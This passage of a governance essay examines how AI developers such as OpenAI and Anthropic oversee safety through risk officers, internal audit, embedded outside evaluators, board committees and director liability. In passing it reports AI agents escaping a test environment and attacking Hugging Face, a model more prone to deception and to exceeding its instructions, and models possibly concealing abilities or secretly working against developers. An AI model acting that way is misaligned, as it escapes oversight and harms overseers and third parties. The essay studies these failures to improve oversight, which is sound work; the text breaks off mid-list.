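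Chen's memo to staff gave another reason, that OpenAI was training models faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. Fast releases leave an outside reviewer little time, so it helps to have safety staff already working with the developers. But they also increase the pressure on everyone involved to agree, which is when a company most needs someone whose boss isn't responsible for the launch.

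The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is a more disputed case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, saying that it still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

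Despite the argument over the word "disbanded", both accounts describe senior staff as responsible for separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job in either. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, but on OpenAI's account Jain has one. That could work if she has the time and staff to look for risks that span several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to get more computing power for improving itself. However, at least two executives, Glaese and Chen, are between her and the chief executive in the reporting line, whereas a bank's CRO under Regulation YY reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

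Many safety leaders left in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the head of ethics, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Gizmodo reports that Achiam had become chief futurist after OpenAI dissolved his Mission Alignment team in February. These departures don't establish that anyone lost a job for objecting to a launch. The company's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left, and one of Axios' sources saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders before a stock market listing.

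An earlier case shows why protection from removal matters even when the facts are unclear. CNN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If dismissing senior risk staff had required a board committee's approval, someone outside the management chain would at least have examined the evidence first.

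### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had quit after three and a half years. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he thought the main problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson arguing that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable.

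Robinson, a safety staffer who quit OpenAI, wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, summarises this as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he is right, hiring better people would not solve the problem, and neither would appointing a chief risk officer who had the same three weeks before each launch as everyone else.

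The strength of this criticism depends on whether the failures are survivable. A company can release a chatbot, find that it gives rude answers and fix it, but it can't learn the same way from a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. Supporters of iterative deployment could answer that small failures in real use expose problems no planner would have thought of, and that nuclear engineers understand their reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model. That is a fair objection to copying nuclear procedures in detail, but a much weaker one to having several independent safeguards, which are most useful when nobody knows which one will fail.

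OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Some of its actions support these claims. In the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin reported in August. A fully captured safety organisation would probably not have achieved either.

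The cancelled launch is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product. It is less informative about the second line, because a clear test failure is the easiest case for anyone to act on. The harder case is a model that narrowly passes while a few people doubt the test. To handle that case, OpenAI could keep the staff who build safeguards inside research, as Chen wants, and move the smaller number who judge whether a model is ready into a separate team with its own computing budget and direct access to the chief executive and the board.

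## Internal audit and outside evaluators inside the company

A risk team with its own computing budget and direct access to the board can still misjudge how good its tests are, and it is badly placed to notice the mistake. In the three lines model, internal audit is responsible for checking this.

Internal audit, which is easy to confuse with external audit and model evaluation, examines the company itself, including how it chose its model tests and what it did with the results. In an external financial audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts against an accounting standard. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models, and the tests of GPT-5 included hacking and deception, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

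### From the audit plan to the follow-up

The IIA updated its global standards for internal auditors in 2024. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies those standards to an AI developer.

The auditors first study the company's aims and its risk register. For each serious risk, they trace how the harm could happen and identify the controls along that path. If the risk is that a customer uses a model for a cyberattack, the controls include tests of the model's hacking ability, the release decision, filters that block harmful answers, customer monitoring and incident response. The auditors could examine any of these, and they call the complete list the audit universe.

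No audit team can examine every item every year, so the head of audit ranks the items by residual risk and proposes a plan, which the board or one of its committees approves. In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allocate 100 days to auditing the tests of hacking ability, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. Board approval is important because managers who set the plan could direct the auditors to minor matters such as travel expenses.

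During fieldwork, the auditors check whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether people follow it. They report each weakness with a rating, its likely consequences, a recommendation, the managers' response and the name of the person responsible for fixing it. They close a finding only when they have evidence that the weakness has been fixed.

The 2024 standards keep the direct line to the board and the unrestricted access that the three lines model already gave internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to be separate from the safety teams as well as the product teams, with no incentives tied to a launch. If auditors can't get enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", they should say they are giving only "limited assurance".

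### An audit of a release gate

Suppose the auditors at the imaginary developer examine its release gate, the checks a model has to pass before customers can use it. They judge it against the company's own rule that the risk team must have tested the exact version customers will get and that somebody must have answered every written objection.

Last year the company made eight major releases and 232 smaller updates. The auditors check all eight releases and a random sample of 30 updates. They compare the digital fingerprint of each file the risk team tested with that of the file that went live, rather than asking the teams whether they followed the rule. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The auditors also read the minutes of the release meetings to look for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, which is one of the tests that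 Gomez and colleagues suggest.

Every objection had received an answer. But for one major release, the fingerprints of the tested and released models didn't match, because engineers had trained the model for four more days after the test. Three of the 30 sampled updates skipped the gate because the product team had classed them as too minor, and one of them gave the model access to the web. If a tenth of all updates skipped the gate, the total for the year would be about 23, although a sample of this size is also consistent with as few as 6 or as many as 60.

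The first problem arose because people broke a sound rule, while the second comes from a badly designed rule that lets the product team decide whether it applies to its own work. The auditors rate the finding as high. They recommend that the launch software block any file without a matching test, and that the risk team decide which updates are minor. The managers agree, make the head of infrastructure responsible and promise both changes within 60 days. The risk team retests the live model immediately.

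The board's audit committee receives a one-page report showing that one of the eight approvals the directors relied on was for an untested version, and that roughly one update in ten skipped the gate. The report also gives the retest results and the due date for the fix. After 60 days, the auditors try to launch an untested file on a copy of the system and draw a new sample of updates. If any of those updates skipped the gate, the finding stays open and the committee hears why.

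An outside laboratory that evaluated the earlier version could have described its abilities perfectly and still missed all of this. The audit, in turn, doesn't establish whether the risk team's tests measure the right things.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers should worry about failing to detect what their models can do. A company may never test for a particular ability, or its laboratory results may not hold in real use. The people who build a model often test it themselves, and the model might conceal its abilities. Internal auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and, if they have the skills, look for deception themselves.

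Outside evaluators working inside the company could also check whether it follows its safety framework. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Reading the framework won't reveal whether that incentive influenced their decision, but attending the meetings might.

Schuett also argues that directors need a source of information independent of the executives, as he does in his paper on the three lines. Here he adds the example of OpenAI's directors, who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. He accepts that nobody can tell whether auditors would have changed anything. He further argues that auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer might find an auditor easier to trust than a manager, and dangerous technical details would stay inside the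 company.

He names three limits:

- Internal audit adds friction. If auditors had found flaws in OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4, the release might have slipped by further weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay could be in the company's interest as well as society's.
- Senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, whatever the reporting line. He therefore wants outside assurance as well.
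- The benefits depend on the people, and few candidates know both auditing and AI.

The third limit may be the most serious in practice, because auditors who can't read a training log depend on the research team, as an ill-equipped risk team does. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. No frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote, so he had no example to study.

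### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues examine how to set up such a function. They base their analysis on professional standards and examples from elsewhere, and they didn't test any of the designs in a company. Their ratings of cost and friction are judgements.

The first choice is what to audit.

| Level | What the auditors check | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests find dangerous abilities and filters withstand attack | Examines the source of the danger | Expensive, can hold up releases, and goes out of date fastest |
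| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Shows whether controls work in real use, and suits ordinary IT auditors | Can't measure how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, with what information, and who can stop it | Cheapest, and stays valid longest | Can look sound while the technical controls fail |

Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017, illustrates the last weakness. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left a known software flaw unpatched. Auditing at several levels covers these gaps but has the highest total cost.

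Choosing between employees and an outside firm to do the work means weighing secrecy against credibility. Employees already work inside the company's security systems and can follow a problem for years, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. An outside firm can start quickly. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. But an outside firm knows the company less well, and the company has to share sensitive material with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an employed head of audit brings in specialists as needed.

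Deciding how often to audit is harder for an AI developer than for a bank. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. Quarterly audits would take safety staff away from their work for interviews and document requests. Gomez and colleagues propose keeping annual audits for stable matters such as decision rights, adding short reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident, and automating checks of things like access logs. The automated checks would then need to be audited too. They also recommend revising the audit plan during the year, since this takes little effort.

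How much access to give auditors is the most delicate choice, because an auditor who can open the model weights is one more person a thief could bribe. Under tiered access, general auditors read policies and committee papers on normal company systems, and only technical evaluators see weights or the records of security incidents. They work in a clean room, a closed computing environment that has no outside network, clipboard or external drives and logs everything they do. For the most sensitive material, they must go to a secure room at headquarters. A company can also limit how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can run, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the private reasoning of two models.

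Restricting access further makes theft less likely but weakens the audit. In the release gate example, auditors without the server logs could have confirmed only that the company had a rule.

### The evaluators who moved in

In 2026 developers began giving outside evaluators access to their internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The first took place in March, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The exercise exposed several previously unknown weaknesses.

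The main argument for placing outside evaluators inside the company is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before any final version of the model existed. After the attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

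Anthropic went furthest in giving outside evaluators access inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members use company laptops and offices. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

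A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the terms. Other terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
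| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the promise unmet, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily.

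### Who can redact, who can delay and who pays

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report).

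These rules allowed a lot of redaction. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an earlier exercise with four developers, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

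A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Her concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress could also harm the public. But it is a better reason for withholding the evidence from the public than for refusing to let a parliamentary committee read it in confidence.

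OpenAI can ask its evaluators to redact confidential information and delay publication, but it can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. This could keep Apollo from publishing a warning from an engineer who knows that a test is useless but has nothing in writing. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. Both evaluators can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

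METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though the companies provide the computing. Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is its host. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself discloses the social ties. The point about authority is the strongest, and it undermines Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, since a bank can't remove its examiner. Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would have to explain itself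 publicly, which gives some protection while people are paying attention.

### What nobody has been asked to check

The embedded evaluators know far more about AI than most auditors. Their biggest advantage for the public, though, is that they can publish their findings. An internal auditor's report normally goes no further than the board, and if the directors ignore it, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

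The outside evaluators don't replace the third line, however. Internal auditors list everything that could go wrong and ask the board to approve what they will examine, whereas OpenAI's evaluators examine subjects they negotiated with the company. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. None of the four subjects at OpenAI covers whether release decisions follow the company's rules, how well it protects its weights or how quickly it warns outsiders about an incident. The gap is smaller at Anthropic, where METR's broader role includes incidents and safety practices, but six people can't cover a whole company.

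Follow-up is also limited. Transluce's six-week assessment will end before OpenAI can fix much, although the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with public reports at least every quarter. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress.

Transluce's terms resemble proper internal audit in one respect. It sends its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes over access directly to that committee. A developer could build on this by employing a head of audit who hosts the evaluators under a board-approved plan. The evaluators' access would then depend on the board instead of the executives whose work they examine. The IIA's standards already call for heads of audit to coordinate with outside providers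 and consider relying on their work.

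## Board committees that oversee AI safety

An auditor's finding or a chief risk officer's objection has no effect until someone with authority acts on it, and only the board has authority over the chief executive. Boards usually delegate detailed work to committees of a few directors. Almost every large company has an audit committee, and some add a safety committee, as Boeing did after two 737 MAX crashes.

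### What a committee can do and what it needs

Suppose the board of the imaginary developer sets up a safety committee of three directors. The committee could set the 0.1% limit on the risk from stolen weights and require managers to ask before changing it. It could also receive reports directly from the CRO and the auditors, pay an outside security firm for a second opinion, and stop Monday's launch. The power to stop a launch is of little use unless the committee receives those direct reports beforehand.

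The committee's members also need to be independent. A chief executive who sits on the committee is reviewing their own decision, and a director who owns a lot of the company's shares has the same conflict of interest as a chief risk officer who does. At least one member needs enough technical knowledge to ask why the company simulated only 40 thefts.

If a director has 100 hours a year for safety and divides them among the developer's eight major releases, each release gets about 12 hours and the 232 smaller updates get none.

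Information is probably the hardest of these to secure, since the chief executive normally decides what the directors read. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that chief executive Sam Altman once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This is one witness's account, and Murati now runs another AI company. But if a chief executive could mislead a senior colleague about a safety review, a part-time director with no other source of information would have little chance of finding out.

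### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee started out with little independence. When the company announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). Its first job was to review the company's safeguards within 90 days. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone (Peters, The Verge). Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it could delay a launch.

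The committee's present powers come from a deal over OpenAI's corporate structure. In October 2025 the company's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and appoints its directors. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

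- It belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the commercial company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get.
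- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit has to warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

On paper, this is much more than a bank's risk committee must have. The state can also take a dispute over the terms to court. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

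The mission-only duty addresses whose losses count, so directors can't argue that a three-month delay would cost shareholders too much. They could still argue that a less careful competitor will take the lead, or that patients are waiting for drugs a better model might find, because those are claims about humanity's interests. The directors still have to judge whether such arguments justify launching.

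The two boards share most of their members, which weakens the separation between them. In the summer of 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also a director of the commercial company. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two new directors, David Vélez of the Latin American bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. Both companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the deal by two advocacy groups that had considered the restructuring a major loss for the public. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but a yearly course is unlikely to make much difference to someone who hears about revenue at one meeting and safety at the next.

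Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee in September. The foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the commercial board. The recapitalization deal required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano clearly meets this requirement under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It is less clear whether he meets California's terms, which require a "current" nonprofit director. That could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

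In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

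### How the committee has used its power

There is little evidence for applying that test. The best is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he recalled no pushback.

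So the committee has used its power, and the company complied. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath. The public doesn't know which models he meant, what was wrong with them or how long the delays lasted. His testimony is consistent with either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better security, and only the second would be much evidence of how the company behaves when a delay is expensive.

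The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for the committee, whose part in the events before it is unknown. According to the advocacy groups' chronology, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

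Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include the decision to restart a dangerous test even when no release is involved. But OpenAI has never published the contract behind the approval right or explained what it counts as a safety and security action. Even a clear right would have been useless unless somebody told the directors what had happened on 27 June. It would help to have a standing rule that managers must notify the chair within a day whenever a model gets unauthorised internet access, and that the test stays off until the committee agrees to restart it.

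OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation into the incident. That is a sensible use of the committee, but its directors work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The nonprofit's directors could fix a staff shortage, because the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, does not seem to be planning to hire investigators. He testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company "ensures safety".

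In September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more willing to exceed its instructions. He describes the cancellation as the company's decision and doesn't mention the committee. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had no part in it or whether managers cancelled the launch because they expected the committee to stop it, which is how a credible veto should usually work.

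Jackson mainly objects that no private company should make this decision, because the next decision may go the other way and competitors may be less careful. A strong committee only partly addresses this objection. Its members owe a duty to the mission, and a state official can enforce the terms of the deal, but the members are still directors of an OpenAI entity judging OpenAI's models, and they have no authority over other companies' models.

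The committee also needs employees to be willing to speak to it. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that staff no longer knew which contacts with outside safety organisations the company allowed. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the norms of the time. This is one side of a dispute, and the dismissals may have been justified. Either way, the committee could hear less from staff, since an engineer who is unsure of the rules will probably keep quiet. The committee could reduce the damage by publishing a way for staff to reach Kolter or Christiano without going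 through a manager. It already has one source outside the management chain, Transluce, which will send it unredacted findings.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main safeguard sits above the board's committees, in the choice of directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to profits.

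The founders hold another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust picks four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. Two of the founders are on the board, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as chair. The listing makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it must have an independent audit committee but doesn't need a majority of independent directors.

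| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Require safeguards or halt a release | Elect and remove four of the seven directors |
| Who decides on a release first | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What company directors weigh on safety | The mission only | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit purpose |

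The trustees elected four of the board's seven directors, enough to win a vote. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to launch in the next few days, they could press those four to stop the launch and replace them if they refused. But this takes time, and the directors may reasonably feel that they don't have to decide as the trustees wish. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board.

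Anthropic's scaling policy fills some of the gap. According to Anthropic, the trust has powers over external review and, since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, a right to regular briefings. An external review is valuable because it gives the trustees evidence that executives didn't prepare. But the right to commission one doesn't let the trustees stop a launch while the reviewer works, and Anthropic can change the policy more easily than its charter.

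The trust's independence depends heavily on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more sceptical. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. To him, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it would be good at catching self-dealing or a failing chief executive, but much worse at spotting a flawed test of a model's hacking ability.

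Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have neither a nonprofit parent nor a trust that elects directors. Founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors have more freedom to oppose the chief executive than directors at the other three companies. But they answer to ordinary investors, who have less reason than a charity to accept a costly delay for the public's benefit.

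### The November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that a board's formal powers can have little effect in practice. The nonprofit's board had full legal control of the company when it dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

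Nobody disputed the board's right to do it. But the company's value lay largely in its staff, who could leave, and in the money and computing power that investors supplied. Staff and investors both stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed, and the directors had given them only one vague phrase as a reason.

An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety of the company's products. People often remember the episode as safety losing to profit, and accounts of what happened inside the boardroom still differ. If the review is right, the crisis tested whether a board can remove a popular chief executive. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if a board blocked an important model for six months.

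Blocking a launch may well go better than dismissing the chief executive did, because it is a much smaller step and the directors could point to a failed test. Many of the staff might also support the committee this time, since Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" the development of frontier AI. Investors' reactions are harder to predict, particularly with a stock market listing in prospect, because a long delay to the main product would cost them money however good the reason was.

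If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust by voting. The trustees' power over the company would therefore be weakest when the founders and staff agree, as people who have spent years building the same model often do.

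## When directors and named managers answer personally

A safety committee is more likely to use its power to stop a release if its members stand to lose something by staying silent. Shareholders of Delaware companies, which include roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, can sue directors and officers who neglect their duty of oversight. British and Australian regulators make financial firms name the manager responsible for each area, and can act against that manager when something goes wrong. Delaware plaintiffs have to show bad faith, while a British regulator has to show only that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

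### Caremark and the need for bad faith

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". The rule changed after prosecutors accused Caremark, a health care company, of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark paid about $263 million to settle with governments and private insurers, and shareholders sued its directors for letting this happen.

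In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must make sure the company has a reporting system that brings problems to the board in time. But he called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and thought directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. Under the settlement he approved, the directors paid the company nothing, but the company had to set up a compliance committee of four directors that met at least four times a year.

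Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, adopted this standard for the Supreme Court. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings, known as red flags.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence isn't enough. A Delaware company's charter can free directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so the difference also affects who pays. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, largely because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but it had a reporting system.

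### Mission-critical risks

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved a company similar to the imaginary bakery. Blue Bell made ice cream, and a listeria outbreak killed three of its customers. According to Mondaq, the complaint alleged increasingly serious failures in food safety, with no record that the board discussed them. Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations. As Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, the court replied that nominal compliance didn't imply that the board had done any monitoring. Directors must try to monitor a risk central to the business, though they have wide discretion over how they do it.

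Clovis Oncology, which had staked much of its future on one cancer drug, had a system for board oversight, but its directors allegedly ignored signs that managers were inflating the results of a clinical trial. The Court of Chancery let that claim proceed in 2019. In 2021 it allowed a claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that from 2011 until April 2019 the board had no committee for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The case settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a board safety committee. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the families of the 346 people who died.

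The court extended the duty to officers in a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Officers must watch for red flags within their own area and report them upwards. At the imaginary AI developer, the head of infrastructure would therefore have this duty for the security of the model weights, and the chief executive would have it for the whole company. The court allowed the claim against the McDonald's officer to continue, but later dismissed the claim against the company's directors, who had responded to the problem.

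In all these cases, the judges decided only whether the allegations were strong enough for the lawsuit to continue. Trials are extremely rare. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's blog, thinks the first trial of a public company's director may have been in July 2025, when Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion over the company's privacy failures. The directors settled on the second day and later agreed to a payment of $190 million, about 2% of the claim.

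### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. By then the board had much of what a risk management textbook recommends. It discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in about two and a half years and received reports from a risk register. The shareholders used those reports as evidence, filling 95 pages with alleged red flags.

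Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August. Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, derive four conditions for a red flag from the judgment:

1. The warning must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
2. The directors must actually have seen it.
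3. It must point to misconduct similar to whatever caused the eventual harm.
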